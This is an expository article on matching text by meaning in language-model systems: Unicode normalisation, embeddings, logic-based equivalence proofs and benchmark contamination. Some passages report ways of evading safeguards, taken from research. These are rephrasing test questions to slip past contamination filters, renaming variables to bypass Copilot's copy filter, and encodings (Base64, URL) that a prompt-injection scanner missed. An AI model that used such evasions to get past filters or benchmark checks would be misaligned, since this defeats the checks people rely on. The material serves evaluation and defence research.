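# Matching meaning instead of strings: canonicalisation, semantic verification and drift in language model outputs

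## What does it mean to match meaning rather than strings?

Semantic matching compares texts by their meaning instead of their characters. Software built around large language models has to compare texts when it grades answers, checks whether a question has come up before, keeps test questions out of training data, or monitors a service's replies for changes. The traditional method is string comparison, which treats each text as a sequence of characters. It is fast and perfectly consistent, but it fails when the same idea is worded differently.

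*vCache* (Schroeder, Desai and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how string matching fails with the questions "Which city is Canada's capital?" and "What is the capital of Canada?" The answer to both is Ottawa, but an exact comparison treats them as different, even after lower-casing the letters and removing the punctuation. Counting shared words is worse, because "What is the capital of Cambodia?" differs from "What is the capital of Canada?" in only one word but asks for another city.

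### Canonical forms

One remedy is canonicalisation, which turns every variant of a text into one agreed form, so that a program can go on comparing exactly. In mathematical terms it is a function c such that

c(x) = c(y) exactly when x and y are equivalent.

"Exactly when" sets two conditions. Equivalent texts must end up in the same form, or the program misses a match, and texts with different meanings must end up in different forms, or the program merges them. For whole numbers, stripping the leading zeros is enough to meet both conditions, and it turns 007 into 7. Lower-casing English text fails both, since it merges "US" with "us" and leaves the two Canada questions in different forms.

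Where such a function exists, a program can compute the form of each text once and look it up in an index. Matching a million texts then takes a million computations, while comparing every pair would take about 500 billion.

But if two texts A and B are equivalent exactly when their canonical forms c(A) and c(B) are equal, then equivalence must have the same basic properties as equality. It must be transitive, because if c(A) = c(B) and c(B) = c(C), then c(A) = c(C). It must also hold in both directions and between every text and itself. Mathematicians call a relation with these three properties an equivalence relation, and it sorts texts into classes that don't overlap. If a relation lacks any of these properties, no canonical form can exist for it.

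### Why a similarity score does not give a canonical form

Most software that compares meaning computes a score. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get nearby lists. One such score is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which equals 1 when they point the same way. To turn the score into a yes or a no, someone picks a threshold, and two texts count as a match if their score is at or above it.

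Suppose three texts A, B and C have embeddings that point at 0, 30 and 60 degrees, and the threshold is 0.8. The cosine of 30 degrees is 0.87, so A matches B and B matches C. The cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5, so A does not match C. Such triples are possible at any threshold below 1, and a better embedding model does not remove the problem, because it comes from counting texts as a match when they are only close enough.

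Ordinary words behave in the same way. *Synonymy = Translational Equivalence* (2020) gives the example of "accusation", "charge" and "cost". A charge can be an accusation or a cost, but an accusation is not a cost. *Evolution of a Web-Scale Near Duplicate Image Detection System* (2022) shows an image of a cat turning into an image of a dog through a series of small steps, each well within the criteria for a near-duplicate, with no clear point where the cat becomes a dog. The paper's system first groups all images connected by a chain of matches, then splits those groups to undo the errors. This is sensible engineering, but the designers choose where to split the groups because the images themselves don't settle it.

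### Entailment and judges

Two other tools test for equivalence directly. Entailment is a relation between two texts in which the second must be true if the first is. For example, "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" entails "Ottawa is in Canada", but not the other way round. Two texts that entail each other mean the same thing, so a program can check for equivalence by running an entailment model, which classifies pairs of texts, once in each direction. This equivalence is transitive in logic, but the model makes mistakes. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), which groups a model's answers by meaning in this way, acknowledges that its test is slightly "soft" and so does not strictly yield one unique set of classes. The paper reports no noticeable trouble from this, based on inspecting outputs.

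A judge is a language model that reads one or two texts and gives a verdict, such as whether two answers agree. Its task is narrower when it also has a reference answer, which is known to be correct. A verifier is a program or model that decides whether an answer matches the reference answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* that plain string comparison is enough to verify an answer when the question has a single correct response. Most questions of interest have many correct responses, because a correct answer can be paraphrased in many ways.

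### Equivalent for what?

Chandak and colleagues also require the verifier to decide whether an answer is equivalent to the reference answer in the context of the question. "Ottawa" and "Ottawa, Ontario" are equivalent answers to a question about Canada's capital, but not to a question about which province the capital is in. Two texts are therefore semantically equivalent when they say the same thing for the purpose at hand, so that one can replace the other.

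Whether two questions count as the same can depend on the purpose of the comparison, as two school problems show. In one, Emil is 19, and when he turns 24 he will be half his father's age and twice his brother's. In the other, Diane is 16, and when she turns 30 she will be half Alex's age and twice Allison's. Both ask for the sum of the two other people's present ages. The answers are 50 and 47, so the problems must be kept apart in a semantic cache, which answers a new question with the saved answer to an earlier question of similar meaning. Someone checking whether a model was trained on the test questions might well count them as the same. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports finding the pair in a widely used set of mathematics problems and leaves open whether it amounts to contamination.

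For some purposes, the useful relation runs in only one direction. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, call a training example a "semantic duplicate" of a test question if learning to solve the example is enough to solve the question. A general problem can therefore be a duplicate of a special case without the reverse being true. A canonical form could not express this one-way relation, and their study does not need one.

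### False matches, missed matches and base rates

Every matcher makes two kinds of error. A false match (false positive) treats two texts with different meanings as the same, and a missed match (false negative) treats two texts with the same meaning as different. Raising the similarity threshold reduces false matches but increases missed ones. Schroeder and colleagues explain that in a semantic cache, a threshold that is too low gives people the answer to a different question, while one that is too high makes the model do needless work. A cache operator may therefore set an error budget, which is the largest share of all queries that may receive a wrong stored answer.

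How far a match can be trusted depends on how common true paraphrases are, as well as on the matcher's error rates. If 100 of 1,000 pairs of texts are true paraphrases, a matcher that finds 90% of them and wrongly accepts 5% of the other 900 pairs will accept 90 paraphrases and 45 pairs that are not. One in three of its 135 matches is therefore wrong.

The proportion of matches that are wrong depends on the base rate, the share of true paraphrases among all pairs. With 500 paraphrases in the 1,000 pairs, the same matcher would make 450 right matches and 25 wrong ones, so only about one match in twenty would be wrong. With 10 paraphrases, it would make 9 right matches and about 50 wrong ones. Accuracy on a balanced test set, half paraphrases and half not, is therefore a poor guide to how well a matcher will search a large archive, where almost all pairs are unrelated.

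Spiesberger and colleagues estimate that about 4 in 10,000 training examples are semantic duplicates of any given task in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises. Their judge, a language model that they checked against 190 hand-labelled pairs, wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates. At that rate, judging 10,000 examples could produce up to 550 false matches along with the 4 true ones, though the real number would surely be lower because the hand-labelled pairs already looked alike and random pairs are easier to tell apart. They therefore first used an embedding search to select the 0.1% of examples most similar to each task, about 40% of which were true duplicates. A match that the judge accepts from this smaller set is far more likely to be correct, and a stronger model then rechecked the accepted pairs.

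Researchers often combine both kinds of error into one number, the F1 score. It is twice the number of true matches found, divided by the sum of that doubled number, the false matches and the missed matches. For the hypothetical matcher above, it is 180/235, or about 0.77. The score ranges from 0, when a matcher finds no true matches, to 1, when it makes no errors.

### Reworded test questions in training data

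Two recent episodes with language models show what happens when people rely on strings for a job that concerns meaning. One involves benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. A benchmark score means little if the model saw the questions in training, so developers search their training data for them and remove what they find. They have usually searched for shared strings. For GPT-3, OpenAI counted any shared run of 13 words as contamination, and for GPT-4 any shared run of 50 characters.

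In 2023, Yang and colleagues tried to get past such checks. They had a strong language model reword each test question, and reword it again if an overlap check flagged the result. In one question about ducks, "lay 16 eggs per day" became "produce 16 eggs each day". They then trained Llama 2 13B, a fairly small model from Meta, on reworded questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Its score on the original exam rose from 54.8% to 85.9%, about the level of GPT-4 at the time. On a test set of 100 reworded pairs and 100 random ones, a search for shared runs of ten words had an F1 score of 0. Elsewhere, it falsely matched two different questions about group theory because they offered the same four answer options.

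Embeddings did better, though no single similarity threshold worked across subjects. A threshold of 0.8 worked for abstract algebra but missed reworded sociology questions, while 0.4 produced many false matches in algebra. Yang and colleagues recommended using an embedding search to find candidate matches and GPT-4 to judge them, a method that reached F1 scores of 0.94 or more.

The jump in the MMLU score is a worst case, because the model was trained on the disguised exam 16 times, which no developer does by accident. Evidence about accidental exposure has to come from real training data. Yang and colleagues found reworded versions of 8.5% to 18.9% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, in samples from three public datasets.

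Later, more thorough searches have found more contamination. Spiesberger and colleagues searched about 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3's training data, which the model's developers publish in full. They found semantic duplicates of every MBPP task and of 75.9% of the problems they took from CodeForces, a site for programming contests. They then ran the duplicate pairs through the filters described in recent model releases and some standard ones. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the pairs, and all the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a search tool for very large text collections that also accepts near matches, and lists 36 benchmark items that only this soft search flagged as contaminated.

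The 100% figure for MBPP is less alarming than it sounds. One of its tasks is to flatten a nested list, and a large collection of Python code almost certainly contains that. The finding matters because of a training experiment. Spiesberger and colleagues replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, which gave each of those questions the duplicate rate they had estimated for MBPP. After ten passes, three different models scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher on the *other* half of MuSR than the same models trained without the duplicates. For one of the three, part of the gap came from a drop in the score of the version trained without duplicates. In a separate experiment, training on texts that were close to the MuSR questions in embedding space, as measured by cosine similarity, but were not the same problems barely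 changed the score.

### Filters against verbatim copying

The other episode concerns model outputs. Language models memorise parts of their training data and sometimes reproduce them, which can expose private information or infringe copyright. An obvious defence is to block any output that repeats a long string from the training data. GitHub's programming assistant Copilot had an option of this kind in 2022. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) showed that it was easy to get around. Copilot stopped before completing a famous function from the video game Quake when given the original opening, but wrote out the rest with French variable names when the names in the opening were changed to French.

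Copilot's filter was secret, so Ippolito and colleagues built a stricter one. Before the model writes each word, the filter checks whether that word would complete a ten-word sequence found in an index of the training data. If so, the model has to choose another word, which prevents verbatim copies of ten words or more. The filter made outputs less similar to the training text overall, but near-copies still got through, with a changed space, a spelling mistake, or "&" in place of "and". In unfiltered output, counting near-copies as well as exact ones as much as doubled the amount of memorised text. Ippolito and colleagues warn that their cut-off for a near-copy could produce both false positives and false negatives.

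In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues give a model 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a training text and compute the probability that it continues with the next 50. They count a passage as extractable if that probability is at least 1 in 1,000. For OLMo 2 32B, an earlier relative of Olmo 3, 1.42% of sampled Wikipedia passages were extractable word for word, and 2.57% were extractable when continuations within five token edits of the original also counted. For the largest Llama 2 model and *The Great Gatsby*, 1,606 passages met the threshold only when near-copies counted, and 1,289 of those had no chance of being reproduced exactly. The rates stayed close to zero on Wikipedia articles that OLMo 2 could not have seen.

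These figures are lower bounds because the method can miss continuations. They also still depend on counting edits to strings. A typical difference was a space after a dash, which a fixed spacing rule could undo. A paraphrased passage of *Gatsby* would be far more than five edits from the original. These experiments do not measure how much a model can reproduce in paraphrase, which is probably a larger amount.

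### Drift between dates and drift within one run

Comparing meaning also makes it possible to track a system over time. Semantic drift is a change in the meaning of outputs, measured against outputs from an earlier date or step, or against the original text. The choice of baseline greatly affects the measurement.

To measure drift between dates, someone sends the same question to a service in March and again in September and compares the answers. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two answers from the same afternoon also differ. The difference between repeated runs of an unchanged system is the noise floor, and a difference between March and September counts as drift only if it exceeds the noise floor.

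Drift can happen within one run even if the system does not change. When a model rewrites its own text ten times, or carries on a conversation for hours, the meaning can shift a little at each step. Because similarity is not transitive, a program that compares each version only with the one before can miss the drift. Every comparison can clear the threshold, as every image did on the way from the cat to the dog, and the tenth version may still differ in meaning from the original. The program has to keep the original and compare each version with it.

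## Which differences in wording can fixed rules or proofs remove?

Fixed rules can remove many differences between texts, such as different bytes for the same accented letter, differences in letter case, or a different order of fields in a record. These rules work in layers, from the stored bytes upwards, but they do not turn one phrasing into another. To match different phrasings, a program has to represent what each text claims. If it can translate both claims into a formal language, it can sometimes prove that they are equivalent.

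### Characters and their normal forms

Computers store text as bytes, and an encoding determines which bytes represent each character. *Data interference* (Di Cristofaro, 2025) describes problems at this level that arise when linguists build text collections. UTF-8, which about 98% of websites use, needs one byte for "A", two for "£" and three for "€". Windows long relied on UTF-16, which stores the same characters as different bytes. Windows also ends each line with two characters, while Unix-based systems use one. Two copies of the same document can therefore differ in their raw bytes. To remove these differences, a program decodes both copies into code points, the numbers that the Unicode standard assigns to characters, and converts all line endings to one form.

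The same character can still be stored as different code points. "Ç" can be a single code point, or a "C" followed by a separate cedilla. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026), Unicode Standard Annex 15, defines the two as canonically equivalent, meaning that they represent the same character and should always look and behave alike. A program can convert both to one form, called NFC. It first splits every composite character into a base letter and its accents. It then sorts the accents into a fixed order, since the dots on a letter with one above and one below could be stored in either order. Finally, it rejoins letters and accents wherever Unicode composes the pair into a single character. Two strings are canonically equivalent exactly when their NFC forms are identical, so NFC is a canonical form for this narrow kind of equivalence.

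A second form, NFKC, also replaces characters that may look or behave differently from their plain versions, such as circled digits, superscripts and the full-width Latin letters common in East Asian text. It does this in the splitting step. A text might contain the string "ｔｈｅ аrea is x²", with "the" in full-width letters, a Cyrillic "а" at the start of "area", and a zero-width space, which is invisible, between the "r" and the "e" of that word.

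| Part of the string | After NFKC | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Full-width "ｔｈｅ" | Ordinary "the" | A harmless variant disappears |
| Cyrillic "а" | Cyrillic "а" | The look-alike survives |
| Zero-width space | Zero-width space | The invisible character survives |
| "x²" | "x2" | The meaning changes |

The result looks like "the area is x2", but a search for "area" finds nothing in it, which is a missed match. The last row creates a false match, because the string now matches one about a variable called x2. Fractions have a similar problem, since "2¼" comes out looking like "21/4", more than twice the original value. NFC would have left the whole string unchanged.

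The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". It compares NFKC to changing letter case, which helps to identify core meanings but is not always appropriate. NFKC is better suited to restricted material such as usernames than to mathematics.

Joining two normalised strings can produce one that is not normalised, for instance when the first ends in "a" and the second begins with a separate circumflex. A program that builds a prompt from a template and a user's message should therefore normalise after joining them. Stored normalised text stays valid after a Unicode upgrade, because any two versions from 4.1 onwards give the same normal form to a string whose characters exist in both.

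### Look-alikes, invisible characters and letter case

Characters that look alike need a separate procedure. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), or Unicode Technical Standard 39, specifies ways to detect security problems that arise from the large number of Unicode characters. One method computes a "skeleton" of a string. A program splits composite characters without rejoining them, deletes characters that normally have no visible effect, and looks up a prototype for each remaining character, according to *confusable detection without nfkc* by the developer paultendo. Each prototype stands for a group of characters that look alike. Two strings are confusable if they have the same skeleton, according to the documentation of a Rust package on Lib.rs.

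In the string above, this procedure would replace the Cyrillic "а" with a Latin one and delete the zero-width space, so a search for "area" would succeed. But the skeleton groups strings by appearance, which is a poor guide to meaning. Unicode's table gives "m" the prototype "rn", because the two are hard to tell apart in many fonts, so "modem" and "modern" have the same skeleton. This helps to spot an account name that imitates another, but not to decide whether two questions are the same. Documentation on MetaCPAN, a directory of Perl software, therefore limits the skeleton to comparison and advises against displaying, storing or transmitting it.

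The two Unicode procedures can also conflict. paultendo lists 31 characters that the look-alike table and NFKC map to different targets. The long s ("ſ"), an old form of the letter s, becomes "f" in the table and "s" under NFKC. A program that applies NFKC first can no longer match the long s with the "f" it resembles.

Deleting invisible characters can break emojis, because many of them need one such character, the zero-width joiner. In Di Cristofaro's example, the face with spiral eyes consists of a face with crossed-out eyes, a joiner and a "dizzy" symbol, and deleting the joiner leaves two separate emojis. He also ran a short sentence containing emojis and look-alike letters through three text-analysis tools. By his count a person would find 8 words in it, but one tool counted 9 and the other two counted 13.

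Ignoring case can merge words with different meanings. Lower-casing turns "US" into "us", and Unicode's full case-folding rules turn the German "ß" into "ss", so "Maße" (dimensions) and "Masse" (mass) become the same string. In most programming languages, `Total` and `total` are different variables, so ignoring case works for city names but will damage code.

### Structured data

Programs often exchange records in JSON, a text format made of named fields. The records `{"nights": 2.0, "city": "Ottawa"}` and `{"city":"Ottawa","nights":2}` contain the same data but use different characters. RFC 8785, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, defines a single way to write each record. It sorts the fields by name, removes optional spaces and puts every number in a standard format, which turns both records into the second version.

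The scheme doesn't change the order of lists, since that order can carry meaning. It also leaves the text inside fields unchanged, so the two ways of storing "Ç" remain different unless a program normalises them separately. Numbers have to fit the usual 64-bit floating-point format, in which 9007199254740993 rounds to 9007199254740992. Long identification numbers should therefore be stored as text, or two customers could end up with the same number. The scheme cannot match "Ottawa" with "Ottawa, Ontario", which requires an agreed list of city codes.

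Exact comparison can be very reliable when data has a fixed structure. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, studied AP2, a payment protocol for software agents that shop on a person's behalf. Their main defence compares the final shopping cart with a stored record of what the merchant displayed, and rejects unlisted products, changed prices and incorrect totals. It uses no similarity threshold, and it caught all seven kinds of altered cart they tried. But it also accepted all 68 carts in which a misleading product description had led the agent to choose a more expensive item, because those carts matched the listing exactly and no field recorded whether the product was what the buyer had wanted.

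### Checking after normalising

The order of steps also matters. Suppose a filter searches a message for a forbidden phrase, and a later component applies NFKC. A phrase in full-width letters passes the filter and then turns into ordinary letters. Normalising the message before filtering it prevents this. The Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software flaws, lists the mistake as CWE-180, validating before canonicalising.

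The opposite mistake is to normalise a temporary copy of the input, approve it and then send the original to the model. The model then receives characters that the filter never checked, and may well respond differently than it would to the normalised copy. So the filter has to check the same string that the model receives.

NFKC catches disguised letters but also changes "x²" to "x2". A reasonable compromise is to send the model the NFC form, run the same check on that form and on harsher versions of it, such as the NFKC form and the skeleton, and count a hit in any of them. The harsher versions are used only for checking, so their damage to the meaning never reaches the model. Louck and colleagues study a similar text scanner, which runs several tests and takes the most severe verdict. They prove that adding another test can never turn a block into a pass. It can, however, add false alarms.

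Their scanner reads merchants' product descriptions and looks for hidden instructions. They report which disguises it detects without a separate decoding step:

| Result | Encodings |
|---|---|
| Detected | Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes, zero-width characters, HTML entities, full-width Latin letters, prose in six languages other than English, code blocks, HTML and XML comments |
| Partly detected | Identifiers split across several fields |
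| Not detected | Base64 and URL encoding |
| Not tested | Encodings nested inside one another |

The list includes no detection rates. For nested encodings, Louck and colleagues suggest decoding repeatedly until nothing changes and scanning again after each pass, since a single pass may only uncover another encoded layer.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 1,000 ordinary shopping carts, but it had been calibrated on the same carts. It blocked six of 50 deliberately difficult but harmless texts (12%, with a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 24%). Two were policy texts that set off a rule about Hebrew commands, two contained program code along with words about payment, and two were tutorials with numbered steps. All six alarms came from fixed rules that use patterns in wording or layout as a stand-in for meaning.

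### Proving that two texts are equivalent

No character rule can show that "Canada beat Sweden" and "Sweden lost to Canada" report the same result. A language model can reword both into a standard phrasing, as some defences do with prompts, but there is no guarantee that the rewording preserves the meaning. Alternatively, a program can translate each text into a formal language and test whether each version implies the other. If it proves both implications, the formal versions are guaranteed to be equivalent, though the original texts may not be.

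First-order logic is a common choice. It has predicates such as Student(x) and two quantifiers, "for every" and "there is". To compare formulas φ and ψ, the program gives a solver the formula

¬(φ ↔ ψ),

which says that one of the two is true and the other false. If the solver proves that no possible situation makes this true, φ and ψ are equivalent. If it finds such a situation, it has a counterexample.

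Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, use the sentence "Every student read a book" to show why the translation is difficult. The sentence has two readings:

∀y (Student(y) → ∃x (Book(x) ∧ Read(y, x)))

∃x (Book(x) ∧ ∀y (Student(y) → Read(y, x)))

The first formula allows each student to have read a different book, while the second requires a single book that they all read. If there are two students and each has read only one book, different from the other's, the first formula is true and the second is false. This case is a counterexample to their equivalence.

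Clark and Katz cite recent human audits of translation datasets in which up to 48% of the sentences had more than one legitimate reading. An ambiguous sentence has no single canonical formula. If a program accepts two sentences as equivalent whenever they share a reading, the relation is not transitive. "Every student read a book", for example, matches both "There is a book that every student read" and "Every student read some book or other", but those two do not match each other.

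A program can similarly compare questions about a database by translating them into SQL, the standard query language. A proof that two queries are equivalent has to cover every possible database, because queries with different meanings can return the same rows from one database. For example, "customers in Canada" and "customers in Ottawa" return the same rows if a firm's only Canadian customers live in Ottawa. The proof must also follow SQL's treatment of missing values. "Age is over 30, or age is 30 or less" is always true in ordinary logic, but an SQL query with that condition leaves out customers whose age is missing.

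Mutual implication can be too weak a test of whether two mathematical theorems mean the same thing. Any statement implies a true one, so 2 + 2 = 4 and Fermat's last theorem imply each other despite their different meanings. A useful test has to restrict the prover to short, routine steps that turn one statement into the other.

### FOL-Proof and its four verdicts

Proof moves the risk of error from the comparison to the translation. FOL-Proof, the system that Clark and Katz built, is a check on that step. It takes an English sentence and the formula that a language model produced from it, and decides whether the formula is a faithful translation. No language model takes part in the verdict. A hand-written grammar of English produces the possible analyses of the sentence, and fixed rules turn each analysis into formulas, one for every permitted order of the quantifiers. The program then aligns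 the names of predicates, so that "saw" and "see" agree, and a solver compares the model's formula with each reading. There are four possible verdicts:

- Certified: the formula is equivalent to at least one reading.
- NotDerivable: the search was complete, and the formula is equivalent to none of the readings that the rules can express.
- Abstain: the search was incomplete, the rules did not cover the sentence, or the solver gave no answer within its limits.
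- InvalidCandidate: the formula is malformed, for example because a variable has no quantifier.

Clark and Katz first tested FOL-Proof on formulas that differed from a correct one by a single edit, such as a reversed implication or a missing negation. The formulas represented sentences from ProofWriter and PrOntoQA, two sets of reasoning puzzles in simple English. FOL-Proof rejected all 48,839 altered formulas. It also accepted every correct one, but this was guaranteed because the test used only correct formulas that FOL-Proof had already certified. On the full set of correct ProofWriter formulas, it certified 77.8% and abstained on the rest.

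Formulas that language models actually wrote are a more realistic test. For LongFaithCheck, a new benchmark with longer sentences, three small models produced 3,000 translations. Of these, 1,288 were malformed, 692 were correct, and 1,020 were well-formed but wrong. FOL-Proof accepted all 692 correct translations and ten of the 1,020 wrong ones (about 1%), so about one in 70 of the translations it accepted was wrong by the benchmark's standard. The same small models did much worse as judges. The best of them rejected only half of LongFaithCheck's own altered formulas.

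Every certificate assumes that the sentence can really have each reading the grammar and rules produce, and the ten errors bear on that assumption. Five involved sentences of the form "Some A saw every B", where the certified formula allowed a different A for each B, a reading linguists accept. The other five involved sentences such as "Some guest does not smoke", for which FOL-Proof certified "No guest smokes". The grammar permits this reading, but Clark and Katz acknowledge that speakers would not ordinarily mean it. They note that accuracy rises to 100% if all ten cases count as genuine ambiguity. For someone relying on the match, though, the second five are false matches even though their proofs are valid.

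FOL-Proof also covers only a small part of English. Its default rules exclude words such as "must" and "may", quantifiers such as "most", most statements about time, and pronouns that refer back to earlier sentences. They would exclude "Most customers should receive a refund by Friday" for three of these reasons. FOL-Proof does not resolve synonyms, so a formula with Pupil(x) would fail for a sentence about students. Each benchmark also needed its own conventions, which a language model helped to write and the researchers tested partly on benchmark cases, so the error rates may well be higher on unfamiliar text.

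Abstaining on individual sentences can leave many tasks unanswered when each task involves many sentences. Clark and Katz used FOL-Proof to screen puzzles for a reasoning program, which answered a puzzle only if every sentence in it had a certificate. All its answers were correct, but it answered just 25.5% of the ProofWriter puzzles, 56.7% of those in PrOntoQA and 70.2% of those in RuleTaker, a similar set. Even if each sentence had a 90% chance of a certificate, independently of the others, only about a fifth of 15-sentence puzzles would be answered.

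### How paraphrases affect translation into Lean

Without such a check, the result depends on how the language model happens to translate each wording. Moore and Shah (2025), in *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing*, studied this for mathematics. They had two models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write paraphrases of undergraduate-level theorems and translate them into Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check proofs. They then measured how often the translation compiled, meaning that Lean accepted it as well-formed. These are the rates on the first attempt:

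| Translating model | Original wording | GPT-4o-mini's paraphrase | Claude 3.7 Sonnet's paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 9.7% | 7.3% | 7.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.5% | 45.3% | 47.2% |

Paraphrasing lowered the rate for one model and raised it for the other, and the pattern held when each model had ten attempts. Results were mixed in Isabelle, another proof system, where Claude's first-attempt rate on competition problems rose from 10.7% to 12.7% with GPT-4o-mini's paraphrases but fell to 8.2% with Claude's own.

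Part of the rise in Lean may come from how Moore and Shah made the paraphrases. The models wrote them from the formal statements instead of the original English, so the new wording may already have been closer to Lean. The paraphrasing may also have changed the meaning. To check this, Moore and Shah relied on average cosine similarities of about 0.62 to 0.78, which they consider high. Compiling is also a weak test, because a well-formed theorem can state the wrong thing.

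The experiment does show that a translator's output can depend on wording, which is the dependence a proof of equivalence is supposed to remove. If the translator gives two paraphrases formulas with different meanings, even a perfect solver will report that the formulas differ, and the program will miss the match. If the translator drops the same condition from two different statements, the solver may prove a false match.

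### What no program can decide

Even a perfect translation would not make every comparison decidable. Polynomials have a canonical form that is easy to compute by multiplying out the brackets and collecting the terms, so (x + 1)² becomes x² + 2x + 1. Programs that grade mathematical answers use this sort of algebra once they have parsed the answer. Richer formulas can combine rational numbers, π, the logarithm of 2 and a variable x through arithmetic, sines, exponentials and absolute values. In 1968 Daniel Richardson proved that no program can always decide whether such a formula equals zero for every x. Two formulas are equal when their difference is always zero, so no program can always decide whether two of these formulas are equal. Nor can any program compute a canonical form for all of them, because comparing two canonical forms would show whether the formulas were equal.

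Similarly, no algorithm can decide for every pair of computer programs whether they always give the same output, although tools can prove that many particular pairs do. Equivalence of SQL queries is also undecidable in general, but it is decidable for simple queries that only join tables and select rows by exact values, if duplicate rows do not matter.

In first-order logic, a systematic search will eventually find a proof if two formulas are equivalent, but it may run forever if they are not. No program can always determine in advance which case applies, so solvers stop after a fixed time. FOL-Proof allows three seconds per comparison by default and abstains if an unresolved comparison could have changed the verdict.

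However, undecidability seems to have mattered little in those experiments. The abstentions that Clark and Katz explain came from sentences that the rules did not cover and from searches through too many possible analyses of the English, not from the solver.

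## How well do embeddings separate paraphrases from near misses?

Proofs cover only a narrow part of English, while an embedding model can score the similarity of any two texts. The score separates paraphrases from unrelated texts fairly well. It does much worse with near misses, which are pairs of texts that have similar wording or the same topic but need different answers.

### How training places related texts together

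A sentence-embedding model is a neural network whose embeddings usually contain several hundred to a few thousand numbers. Its developers train it on pairs of texts that belong together, such as two wordings of a question, or a question and a passage that answers it. Gill, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *MeanCache*, combined two common training objectives for a semantic cache that runs on the user's own device. One, called contrastive loss, pushes apart the embeddings of questions that are not duplicates. The other, multiple-negatives ranking loss, pulls duplicates together. It takes a batch of matching pairs (a₁, b₁), (a₂, b₂) and so on, and for each text aᵢ it treats the partners of all the other texts as wrong answers. The loss for aᵢ is

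−log [ exp(s(aᵢ, bᵢ)/T) / Σⱼ exp(s(aᵢ, bⱼ)/T) ],

where s is cosine similarity and T is a constant that controls how heavily close competitors count. The loss is small when aᵢ is much closer to its own partner than to the others.

Those competitors are usually about other subjects. If aᵢ is "What is the capital of Canada?", the rest of the batch might concern phone batteries and income tax, so the model can reach a low loss just by recognising the subject. Little in this training rewards it for distinguishing that question from one about Canada's largest city. Developers can add near misses to the batch, but the model then learns mainly the kinds of difference they thought to include.

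Embedding similarity measures relatedness, and related texts can have opposite answers. *MVR-cache* (Noshad, Zheng and Wu, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks whether a review is friendly, followed by a favourable review of a crime drama. The prompt's nearest neighbour in the cache contained an unfavourable review of the same kind of drama.

### Negations, numbers, dates and constraints

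Changing one word is often enough to reverse an instruction, while a faithful paraphrase may replace nearly every word. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, measured this overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of words two texts share divided by the number that occur in either. Naturally written reversals scored about 0.72 against the original, and full paraphrases scored about 0.06. A similarity score that tracks wording will therefore rank the reversal above the paraphrase.

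Frias tested nine embedding set-ups on two tasks and reported the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen faithful paraphrase scores higher than a randomly chosen altered text. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. On naturally written pairs, the AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of the 18 tests, which means that in those tests every reversal scored higher than every paraphrase.

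Frias points out that this comparison exaggerates the problem, because the sentences closer in wording are always the ones further apart in meaning. He therefore wrote four variants of each of 20 sentences, two with the same meaning and two with the opposite meaning, with one of each two close to the original wording and the other far from it. When he compared only variants with similar amounts of shared wording, the AUROC ranged from 0.44 to 0.815. The two best models, bge and mxbai, reached 0.79 to 0.90 when the contrast was between a reversal and a paraphrase equally close in wording. Some embeddings therefore capture much of the distinction, though 80 pairs by one author is a small test.

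The same audit covered a working program that checks whether a rewritten instruction still means the same, and raises an alarm if the cosine similarity falls below 0.60. It raised no alarm on any of 56 altered instructions, whose scores ran from 0.832 to 0.9997. Changing "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" scored 0.9608. Frias also gives the AUROC for each kind of change, on the project's own texts and on a set from a separate writing session:

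| Change | Project's own texts | Separate texts |
|---|---|---|
| "Must" weakened to "should" | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Quantity or unit changed | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Constraint deleted | 0.480 | 0.467 |

Weakened obligations and changed quantities were much harder to distinguish from faithful rewrites than negations were, though negation is reputed to be the hardest case. These figures come from the program's own embedding model, one of the weaker ones in the balanced test, and are based on only 5 and 10 faithful rewrites.

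*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) presents a larger benchmark that focuses on numbers. It has 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differ only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?" the right answer gives an investor a 20% stake and the wrong one a 5% stake. A model passes if it embeds the question closer to the right answer than to the wrong one. Across 13 models and 18 ways of writing the numbers, average accuracy was 54%, against 50% for guessing. Models built on large language models averaged 56% and smaller encoders 51%. The best single result was 74.2%, from NV-Embed-v2 on numbers such as 0.8. On four-digit integers, the models averaged 50%.

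The task is harder than telling two numbers apart, because the question's embedding has to be closer to every number that satisfies "over 15%" than to those that don't. A model could fail it and still give "20%" and "5%" clearly different embeddings. So the benchmark shows that cosine similarity is a poor guide to whether a number fits a condition, but it is weaker evidence about whether embeddings separate pairs such as "grew by 2%" and "grew by 20%".

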